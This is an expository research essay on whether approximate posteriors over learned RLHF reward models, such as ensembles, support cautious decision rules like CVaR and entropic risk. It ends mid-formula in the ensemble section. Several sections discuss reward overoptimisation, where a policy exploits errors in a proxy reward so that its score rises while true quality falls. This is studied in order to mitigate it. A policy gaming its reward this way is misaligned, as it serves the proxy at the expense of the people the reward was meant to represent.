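# Can approximate posteriors over learned reward models support risk-sensitive decisions?

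## Learned reward models and what a posterior over them would be

A reward model is a machine-learning model, trained on human feedback, that gives a numerical score to a response, an action or a trajectory of actions. Developers use one when nobody can write the goal as a formula. People compare pairs of outputs, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model or a robot then learns to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Feedback is always limited, so many reward functions fit it. A Bayesian treatment assigns a probability to each of these functions, and the resulting distribution is the posterior.

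The posterior matters most when one option looks best on average but might be very bad. Suppose ten reward functions fit the feedback equally well. Nine of them score response A at 2 and the tenth scores it at −10, while all ten score response B at 0.5. The averages are 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, so a decision-maker who goes by the average picks A and accepts a one-in-ten chance of disaster. A cautious rule, such as ranking options by their average over the worst tenth of the distribution (conditional value at risk, or CVaR), picks B. An ordinary reward model gives only one number per response, and 0.8 and 0.5 don't show this difference in risk. To apply the cautious rule reliably, a decision-maker needs a posterior that includes the tenth reward function and gives it roughly the right probability. Whether the approximations available for neural networks can provide this is an open question.

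### From comparisons to scores

People find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, so the typical data set consists of prompts $x$, each with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such choices to scores. It assumes that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

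$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose final output layer is replaced by a "head" that outputs a single number (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians). In the simplest case the head is linear. The network turns the prompt and response into a list of features (4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$. This loss is 0.31 for a pair ranked correctly with a reward gap of 1, and 1.31 for a pair ranked incorrectly with the same gap.

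Comparisons fix only the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes none of the preference probabilities, so the absolute level of a reward is arbitrary. If several reward models each have their own offset, taking the lowest of their scores as a cautious estimate is meaningless. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small penalty that pulls the two rewards in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

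Comparisons also carry little information about how bad a bad response is. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the information in a comparison is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 when the two responses are equally good and below 0.007 when the reward gap is 5. Suppose a response has lost all 100 comparisons against an acceptable rival. That record is only about 1.3 times as likely under a gap of 60 as under a gap of 6, so whether the response is rated poor or catastrophic depends almost entirely on the modeller's prior. Collecting comparisons with responses of intermediate quality would help. An average over likely rewards may still be reliable despite this uncertainty, but a rule based on the worst part of the distribution depends on exactly the quantity that the data barely constrain.

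### The posterior, and why nobody can compute it

Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the reward model, so that each setting of $\theta$ is one candidate reward function. The prior $p(\theta)$ states how plausible each setting is before any feedback; a common choice is a Gaussian that favours small weights. The likelihood is the probability of the observed choices under Bradley-Terry. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

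$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(\theta)\,\prod_i \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big)}{\int p(\theta')\,\prod_i \sigma\big(r_{\theta'}(x_i,y_i^+) - r_{\theta'}(x_i,y_i^-)\big)\,d\theta'}.$$

Computing the numerator for one setting of the parameters takes a single pass over the data. The denominator is an integral over every possible setting, as is any average or tail quantity computed from the posterior. A grid with only ten values per weight would have $10^{4096}$ points for the linear head alone, and the whole network has billions of weights. The integrand is a Gaussian multiplied by a series of logistic curves, which has no closed-form integral. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, therefore uses an approximation even for a single linear head on fixed features.

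Ordinary training avoids the integral by keeping only one good setting of $\theta$. The alternatives replace the exact posterior with an approximate one, such as several networks trained with different random seeds or a Gaussian around one trained network.

### Kinds of uncertainty and kinds of error

A forecast that annotators will split evenly between two responses can come from very different states of knowledge. Perhaps half of the posterior sits on a reward function under which 90% of annotators prefer the first response, and half on one under which only 10% do. More labels would settle the matter. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Or perhaps every plausible reward function gives 50%, because the two summaries are equally good and people choose by taste. More labels would change nothing, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. *RewardUQ* separates the two with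 the law of total variance, where $Y$ is the label (1 or 0) and $X$ is the pair:

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X,\theta]\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

The total is 0.25 in both cases. It divides into 0.16 epistemic and 0.09 aleatoric when the reward functions conflict, and it is all aleatoric when they agree on an even split.

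Aleatoric uncertainty is large in practice. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the logistic curve absorbs all of this noise, so any remaining uncertainty about the reward function is epistemic by construction. Some researchers also add random noise to the reward. A cautious rule applied to the combined epistemic and aleatoric spread would then steer away from questions on which people merely have different tastes.

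One way an approximate posterior can mislead is through approximation error, the difference between it and the exact posterior of the same model. Suppose the exact posterior gives 5% probability to reward functions under which some response is disastrous. Five independent draws from that posterior will include none of these reward functions 77% of the time, and the lowest of the response's five scores will then look acceptable. More draws would fix this if each came from the exact posterior.

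If the model and prior are misspecified, meaning that they do not describe how the feedback arose, even the exact posterior is misleading. Bradley-Terry assumes that preferences are transitive and depend only on reward differences, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that both assumptions fail in practice. The standard model also assumes that all annotators share one set of preferences. If 70% of annotators find a response slightly better than its rival and 30% find it harmful, the labels record only which response each annotator preferred. As labels accumulate, the posterior narrows around a reward gap of 0.85 (the logarithm of 70/30) in the response's favour, and its tail soon contains no reward low enough to reflect the harm that the 30% saw.

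### Optimising against a learned reward

The simplest way to use a fitted reward model is best-of-n, which samples $n$ responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. The other common way is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In this setting, researchers call the language model the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

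Both methods move the policy away from where it started, and the standard measure of the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over responses from the new policy, of the log-ratio between their new and old probabilities. For best-of-n it is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or roughly 6 nats (units of natural logarithm) at $n = 1{,}000$. Reinforcement learning can travel much further, so developers usually subtract a penalty and maximise

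$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy. The exact solution is $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. Errors in the reward therefore enter exponentially. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a response whose score is too high by 1 gets 148 times the weight it should have, relative to a response with a correct score.

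The penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy near its starting point, but it is the same whether a score is well founded or mistaken. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that a developer wants the policy to move away from that starting point wherever the improvement is certain. A posterior would in principle allow this, because it could distinguish high scores that every plausible reward function supports from those that only a few support.

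Without such a safeguard, hard optimisation leads to overoptimisation: the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward levels off and then falls. Measuring this with human judges is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the truth by definition. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score along the way. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

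$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

with different fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and declines after that. The researchers chose this form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results at $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$, so their decline came later. In these runs the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, although the researchers warned that this finding might be sensitive to their training settings.

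The design became standard, and Coste and colleagues repeated it with open models and with 25% of the labels deliberately flipped. Its main limitation is that the gold model is itself a neural network, so it doesn't reproduce the mistakes human labellers make about what they want.

### Why accuracy away from the data decides the matter

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true reward mainly to responses leaving the range on which the proxy was trained. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns that longer is better, and optimisation then produces answers so long that this is no longer true. Independent Gaussian noise in the proxy scores would not explain the decline. Choosing high scores would mean choosing partly for noise, and if the noise were as variable as the true reward, only half of each gain in score would be real, but the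 true reward would still rise.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) illustrates this process with a small experiment. The "responses" are points in a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface over the plane, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, trained on comparisons between points near the centre. At first the reward model ranks pairs of points from the policy well. As the policy increases its learned reward and moves outwards, the ranking accuracy drops, and the true reward rises and then falls.

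More data from the starting policy would not fix this. The network cannot represent the true reward exactly, so the parameters that fit best on the starting policy's responses differ from those that fit best on the final policy's responses. With unlimited comparisons from the starting policy, a posterior would concentrate on the first set of parameters. Its spread would vanish, but the error on the final policy's responses would remain.

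Ackermann and colleagues also tried a remedy in language models. They retrained the reward model on the same labels, with more weight on pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. In one set of summarisation runs, their method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 59.6% to 71.7%. But the method also re-anchors the KL penalty to a more recent policy, and that change alone raised the win rate to 67.5%. The language-model results are therefore weaker evidence for the distribution-shift account than the toy experiment is.

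Ordinary validation does not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning. On held-out summarisation data, the 25 smallest models averaged 65.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time. The comparisons support all 25 models about equally, so a true posterior would have to spread its probability over reward functions that differ in this way.

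How far optimisation can safely go depends only weakly on the amount of feedback. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget. By that formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the maximum gain by only 40%, and increasing the KL budget much beyond $\log M$ adds nothing. For the smallest proxy, the experiments do not distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, which explain 99.2% and 99.0% of the variance respectively. For the two larger proxies, trained on labels without noise, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits significantly better. In every setting, $\sqrt{M}$ fits significantly worse.

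One step in their proof shows that if the score is the exact posterior mean of the true reward, under a correct model and prior, then the expected true reward equals the expected score for any policy that chooses on the basis of the comparisons. Optimising the score harder therefore never lowers the true reward on average, so overoptimisation cannot occur. If overoptimisation does occur in practice, either the score is not the exact posterior mean or the model is misspecified. In the proof's idealised setting, a response that appears in no comparison keeps its prior mean, so an optimiser has nothing to exploit there. A trained network instead extrapolates the trend it has fitted, and an ensemble can reveal the problem only where its members extrapolate differently.

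## Rules for choosing under an uncertain reward

A posterior over reward functions gives each response a distribution of scores. Choosing between two responses requires reducing each distribution to a single number, and a risk measure is a rule for doing this. Common risk measures differ mainly in how much weight they give to the reward functions under which a response scores poorly.

A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose ten reward functions are equally likely. Eight score a response 2, and the other two score it −2. All ten score a bland alternative 0.5. In the formulas below, $r$ is the uncertain score of a response, $\mu$ its mean and $s$ its standard deviation.

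### The rules and their formulas

The posterior mean, $\mathbb{E}[r]$, takes no special account of risk. It is 1.2 for the disputed response, which therefore beats the bland one.

Value at risk (VaR) at tail fraction $q$ is the $q$-quantile of the reward, the lowest score $z$ for which $P(r \le z)$ is at least $q$. In the example, VaR is −2 for $q$ up to 0.2 and 2 for any larger $q$. At $q = 0.4$, it would still be 2 if the two dissenting reward functions scored the response −200 instead of −2. At $q = 0.5$, VaR is the median, which Eisenstein and colleagues tried for combining an ensemble's scores.

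Conditional value at risk (CVaR) repairs this blindness by averaging over the whole tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(r) = \frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \mathrm{VaR}_u(r)\,du.$$

At $q = 0.4$, the worst four of the disputed response's ten scores are −2, −2, 2 and 2, so its CVaR is 0 and the bland response ranks higher. The disputed response ranks higher only when $q$ is above about 0.53. If the dissenters had each scored it −200, its CVaR at $q = 0.4$ would be −99.

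This definition requires the quantiles first, which is awkward when a computer has to search over many policies. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round the problem for portfolios of financial assets. Rewritten for rewards, where higher is better, their formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(r) = \max_{t}\Big\{\,t - \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(t - r,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

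The threshold $t$ is a trial value, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below it, divided by $q$. With $q = 0.4$, the threshold $t = 2$ has an average shortfall of 0.8 and gives $2 - 0.8/0.4 = 0$, while $t = 0$ gives −1 and $t = 3$ gives −1.5. The maximum is 0, and the threshold that gives it is the VaR. The expression has a single peak in $t$, and with a finite sample of reward functions the search can often be written as a linear programme. The 1999 derivation assumed continuous distributions. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended CVaR to discrete ones, such as the one an ensemble of ten gives. Optimising VaR for a policy under uncertain rewards, by contrast, is NP-hard, as Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) point out in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*.

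The worst-case rule takes the lowest score that any plausible reward function gives, here −2. It makes sense only for a finite set of reward functions or a bounded range of scores, because the lowest possible score under a Gaussian posterior is minus infinity.

Penalty rules subtract a multiple of the spread from the mean, either $\mu - k s$ or $\mu - k s^2$. The ten scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 and a variance of 2.56. For a Gaussian posterior, a standard-deviation penalty is equivalent to CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for normal distributions gives $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} = \mu - 1.755\,s$. The ten scores are far from Gaussian, and the formula gives −1.61 for them, while their true CVaR at that level is −2.

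Entropic risk, finally, averages an exponential of the score and then takes the logarithm: $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$. A smaller $\beta$ makes it more cautious.

| Rule | Formula | Disputed response |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | $\mathbb{E}[r]$ | 1.2 |
| VaR, $q = 0.4$ | $\min\{z : P(r \le z) \ge q\}$ | 2 |
| CVaR, $q = 0.4$ | mean of the worst fraction $q$ | 0 |
| Worst case | $\min r$ | −2 |
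| Mean minus one standard deviation | $\mu - s$ | −0.4 |
| Mean minus twice the variance | $\mu - 2s^2$ | −3.92 |
| Entropic risk, $\beta = 1$ | $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$ | −0.46 |

The −3.92 is lower than the score from any of the ten reward functions. Under this rule the disputed response loses to one that all ten score −3, even though all ten rate the disputed response higher. The rule therefore violates monotonicity, one of six axioms that Majumdar and Pavone (2017) propose for risk measures in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*. They imagine a regulator who demands a cash deposit before a robot may operate. Monotonicity requires that if one robot costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its deposit is at least as large. The mean, CVaR and the worst case satisfy all six axioms. VaR fails subadditivity, which requires that the deposit for two robots together not exceed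 the sum of their separate deposits. In 2014 the Basel Committee of banking regulators replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

Entropic risk is monotone, but it fails the scaling axiom because doubling every reward does not generally double the entropic risk. The value of $\beta$ therefore has to suit the units of the reward, as does the multiplier on a variance.

### Three rules from one formula

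Coste and colleagues introduced the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty as separate ways of combining reward models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from entropic risk. Their derivation starts from distrust of the posterior $p$ itself. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$ over the response's score, but has to pay for the difference:

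$$\tilde r = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $Q$ to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives $Q^*(r) \propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts weight exponentially toward low scores. Substituting $Q^*$ back into the expression cancels the reward terms and leaves $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$, the entropic risk. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the adversary raises the combined probability of the two low-scoring reward functions from 20% to 93%. This lowers the expected score to −1.73, and the penalty for changing the probabilities adds 1.27, for a total of −0.46.

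When $\beta$ is very large, any change to $p$ is too expensive, and the result is the posterior mean. When $\beta$ approaches zero, changes cost almost nothing and the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score. For the ten reward functions the value is then close to $-2 + 1.61\beta$, where 1.61 is the logarithm of 10/2. Between these limits, an expansion in powers of $1/\beta$ gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{s^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \dots,$$

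where $\kappa_3$ is the third central moment, a measure of lopsidedness. A Gaussian has no terms after the second. The variance penalty is therefore exact for a Gaussian posterior, with the multiplier $k = 1/(2\beta)$.

For a lopsided posterior, dropping the later terms can cause errors in either direction:

| $\beta$ | Exact entropic risk | Mean minus $s^2/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
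| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At $\beta = 1$ the shortened formula gives too high a value, because it omits the large negative third moment that the two dissenters cause. At $\beta = 0.25$ its value falls below every score in the ensemble, and Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the members' scores could justify this. They still recommend the shortened formula as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of members gives poor estimates of the higher moments. To avoid tuning another parameter, they also suggest setting $\beta$ equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, though they acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes. If that coefficient were 0.2, the shortened formula would give the disputed response −5.2, and the exact one would give it −1.68.

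Caution comes from the adversary rather than from Bayes' rule, since the same posterior can also justify optimism. Hahami and colleagues show this using control as inference, which treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is "optimal". Averaging that probability over the posterior gives $+\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is 1.78 in the example, so uncertainty raises the value. Maximising expected reward minus a KL penalty, with no adversary, gives the mean of 1.2.

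CVaR can also be described using an adversary, although it is not a special case of entropic risk. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) uses a version in which the adversary can multiply any probability by up to $1/q$ without penalty. At $q = 0.4$, the adversary can raise the probability of each of the two reward functions that disagree with the rest from 10% to 25%. Together they then have half the probability, and the average score is 0, as before. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for posteriors with heavy tails, where estimates of the exponential average become unstable.

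Neither adversary can give weight to a reward function that the posterior excludes. If all ten reward functions give a response a score of 2, every rule in the first table returns 2, however bad the response really is.

### Uncertain rewards and uncertain outcomes

The same ten numbers could describe a different kind of risk. Suppose the reward function is known, and a policy's responses score 2 on eight prompts out of ten and −2 on the other two. The mean is still 1.2 and CVaR at $q = 0.4$ is still 0, but the tail now consists of responses known to be bad. Users would get such responses regularly, and more feedback about the reward would not reduce them. In the original example, the response has an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being bad, and more feedback could settle which it is.

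Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two risks by where they apply a concave utility function $U$, one that counts losses more heavily than gains. They study agents with uncertain models of their environment, but the distinction carries over to uncertain rewards. With $\theta$ for the unknown reward function and $R$ for the total reward, the two objectives are

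$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(R)\mid\theta\big]}_{\text{caution about outcomes}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\,U\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid\theta]\big)}_{\text{caution about one's ignorance}}.$$

The second objective averages over chance outcomes first, then takes CVaR over reward functions. For the policy with the known reward, the average is 1.2 under every reward function, so CVaR is also 1.2 at every $q$. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis consider this kind of caution more relevant to problems such as autonomous driving, where the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge.

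Some work on risk-averse alignment does not address uncertainty about the reward. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, steer an image generator using a mixture of average cost and CVaR, where the tail contains the worst images under one fixed reward, such as an aesthetic score. Their method improves the worst scores, but it offers no protection if the aesthetic score is wrong about a whole style of image, because it considers no other estimate of the reward.

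A single rule can also guard against both risks at once. Rigter and colleagues give the example of a taxi whose route planner does not know the day's traffic and also faces random delays at lights. They apply CVaR to the total travel time and show that the adversary then divides its budget multiplicatively between the two risks. At $q = 0.1$ the budget is a factor of 10, so the adversary could make bad traffic five times as likely and an unlucky run of lights twice as likely. When the doubt is about a learned reward, however, the combined tail also includes chance events that better feedback could not remove.

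### Caution about a response and caution about a policy

A policy produces many responses, and caution can apply to each one or to their average. The two give different results. Suppose that two reward functions are equally likely and that a policy gives two responses equally often. One reward function scores them 2 and −2, the other −2 and 2. The minimum for each response is −2, so the average of the minima is −2. Yet the policy's average reward is 0 under both reward functions, so its worst case is 0. In general,

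$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\min_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

This holds because the adversary can pick a new reward function for every response on the left side, but must pick one for the whole policy on the right. CVaR, entropic risk and both spread penalties satisfy the same inequality. For CVaR, it follows from Majumdar and Pavone's axioms, because subadditivity and scaling together imply that mixing options never adds risk.

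Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, built a training method on this difference. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of the network's last-layer features $e(x,y)$ and let the adversary choose any weights within an ellipsoid around the fitted ones. For a single response, the largest possible reduction is

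$$b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e},$$

where $b$ sets the size of the ellipsoid and $M$ summarises the features in the training data. The reduction is large when the features are unlike those in the data. For a whole policy, the average feature vector takes the place of $e$, so uncertain features that point in opposite directions cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy-level rule is less pessimistic than penalties on each response.

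The policy-level rule is more consistent with a posterior over reward functions, because a single true reward function applies to every prompt. However, under this rule, large gains on many prompts can outweigh a disaster on one. That is reasonable only if the scores measure severity accurately, and comparisons provide little information about how bad a bad response is. Being cautious about each response separately gives some protection against this mistake. It is also easier to implement, because it produces one score per response and works with ordinary reinforcement learning.

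The policy-level rule also needs more information, because it depends on which responses do badly under the same reward function. An ensemble keeps this information, since each member scores every response, but a separate mean and variance for each response would lose it. The derivation by Hahami and colleagues starts from a separate distribution for each response, so it belongs on the stricter side of the inequality.

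### The constant that comparisons leave open

All of these rules assume that the scores of different reward functions share a common zero, but comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in each function's scores for a prompt. These constants can change how the minimum ranks responses, but not how the posterior mean ranks them, because they average to a single number that shifts all responses to the prompt equally.

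The worst-case rule's choice can depend on an arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 1 and 0, and another scores them at −1 and 2. The minima are −1 for A and 0 for B, so the rule picks B. Adding 5 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its predictions, but the minima become 1 for A and 0 for B, so the rule picks A. Such constants also affect the standard deviation across models. Two models that agree about every comparison but differ by a constant of 4 have a standard deviation of 2 on every response.

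One fix is to centre the scores. This is simple for a fixed list of items, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) constrains the scores to sum to zero. A language model's possible responses are not a fixed list, so developers instead use penalties during training, such as the one from Eisenstein and colleagues. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for collecting preference data, adds a similar term so that the variance across the ensemble's output heads reflects real uncertainty. These penalties act only on the training pairs, so the constants could drift apart again on unfamiliar prompts. Models trained on ratings of single responses, such as toxicity labels, do not have this problem.

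Centring would be of little use if reward models disagreed only on constants. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) tested whether they do, using ten reward models on four sets of prompts covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The difference in reward between the accepted and rejected responses, from which any constant cancels, also varied substantially across the models, so they disagreed on more than constants.

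The other fix is to measure each response against a baseline. The constant cancels in the difference $r_\theta(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y_{\text{ref}})$ on every prompt, familiar or not. Zhang and colleagues subtract the reward of reference responses, and Brown and colleagues offer a similar option for robots, with a human demonstration as the baseline.

But a cautious rule tends to favour whichever option is the baseline, because the baseline carries no uncertainty relative to itself. In the example with A and B, taking A as the baseline gives A a score of 0 under both models and B scores of −1 and 3, so the worst-case rule chooses A. With B as the baseline, A scores 1 and −3, and the rule chooses B. Favouring the baseline suits a developer who has a well-tested policy and wants to avoid making it worse. If the baseline is itself harmful under some plausible reward functions, however, the subtraction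 hides that risk.

### The case for caution and the expected-utility objection

Expected-utility theory holds that a rational agent maximises its average utility over everything it does not know, so a posterior's tail matters only through its contribution to the mean. Ramachandran and Amir prove the corresponding result for learned rewards in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For any fixed policy, the expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards in different states, and the weights depend only on the policy and the environment. Averaging over reward functions therefore gives the same total as using the mean reward in each state. The policy that is best for the posterior mean reward also has the highest expected true reward, and no cautious rule can beat it by that standard. If −2 understates how bad a response would be, the theory implies that the −2 should be corrected.

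Cautious rules also break principles that many theorists regard as basic. CVaR, for example, violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two options should not depend on circumstances in which they have the same outcome. Suppose that response F scores 0 under one of ten reward functions and 5 under eight others, while G scores 1 under all nine. The tenth reward function gives F and G the same score. If that score is 5, CVaR at $q = 0.2$ is 2.5 for F and 1 for G. If it is −10, the values are −5 and −4.5. Changing the score that F and G share therefore switches the preference from F to G.

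In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) develop a systematic alternative, in which the decision-maker computes an option's expected utility under each candidate model, applies an increasing function $\phi$ to each result and averages over the models. A concave $\phi$ represents aversion to not knowing which model is right. If the models are reward functions and $\phi(v) = -e^{-v/\beta}$, this rule ranks policies by the policy-level form of entropic risk. Denti and Pomatto (2022) show that such preferences rest on a joint weakening of the sure-thing principle and a related axiom about mixtures. The defence is therefore coherent, but it requires the decision-maker to give up the principles that the objection relies on. Majumdar and Pavone note that people in experiments avoid unknown probabilities, but this does not show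 that a machine should do the same.

Another reply is that a learned reward may not be a utility. A Bradley-Terry score measures how reliably people prefer one response to another, and people can agree almost unanimously about a trivial difference. A concave conversion from scores to utilities may therefore be appropriate, and expected-utility theory allows it. But the conversion would have to apply to bad outcomes from every source, including chance, so it would not treat ignorance about the reward differently from other sources of risk.

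The argument for caution that best fits approximate posteriors is that they may be wrong. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem concerns expectations under the posterior, which match reality only if the posterior is right. An optimiser favours responses with high estimated mean rewards, including those whose means are overestimated. The adversary in the entropic derivation guards against such errors, and someone who accepts expected utility can adopt this safeguard without valuing caution for its own sake. The safeguard works only when the approximate posterior still gives some weight to reward functions under which the overestimated responses score lower.

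How cautious to be depends on the application. Brown and colleagues contrast a self-driving car that meets an unknown object on the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should treat the object as a hazard, but a mistake by the vacuum cleaner would do little harm. Even the car should not be purely cautious, because it might then never merge onto a busy motorway. They therefore maximise $w\,\mathbb{E}[r] + (1-w)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q(r)$, with a weight $w$ that the user sets. For the ten reward functions at $q = 0.2$, the disputed response scores higher than the bland one only if $w$ exceeds 0.78.

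## How ensembles, dropout, Laplace and MCMC approximate a posterior

Developers approximate the exact posterior in four main ways. They train several reward models (an ensemble), switch off random parts of one model (dropout), fit a Gaussian around the trained weights (the Laplace approximation) or sample possible weights with a random walk (Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC). The methods differ most on responses unlike the training data. The training comparisons provide little information about those responses, so each method's assumptions largely determine the spread of its reward estimates.

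### Ensembles

A developer builds an ensemble by training $K$ copies of the reward model on the Bradley-Terry loss, each with a different random seed and sometimes different data. Each copy scores the response, and the developer can use the $K$ scores directly in any cautious rule or reduce them to a mean and a standard deviation. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of Bayesian methods, describes the ensemble as a sum of point masses, each at a mode, or peak, of the posterior. The ensemble shows where separate good solutions lie, but not how wide the region around each one is.

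A small ensemble represents the tail coarsely. With five members, CVaR at any $q$ up to 0.2 is the lowest score. The lowest score also falls on average as the ensemble grows, which makes it a more conservative estimate. If the posterior were Gaussian and every member an exact draw from it, the lowest of three scores would lie 0.85 standard deviations below the mean on average, the lowest of five 1.16 and the lowest of ten 1.54. The CVaR of the same Gaussian at $q = 0.1$ lies 1.755 standard deviations below the mean.

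Ordinary training drives every member of an ensemble towards a peak of the posterior, so Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues are too generous to it when they write in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) that an ensemble in principle samples from the true posterior. The clearest case is a linear head on frozen features, whose loss has a single minimum when large weights are penalised. A hundred such heads trained to convergence from different seeds would be identical and show no uncertainty.

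Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what it takes to get real posterior samples from an optimiser. In linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance $v$ and a Gaussian prior of precision $\rho$ (one over the prior variance), member $k$ should solve

$$\theta_k = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{v}\sum_i \big(\tilde y_i - \theta^\top x_i\big)^2 + \rho\,\|\theta - \tilde\theta_k\|^2.$$

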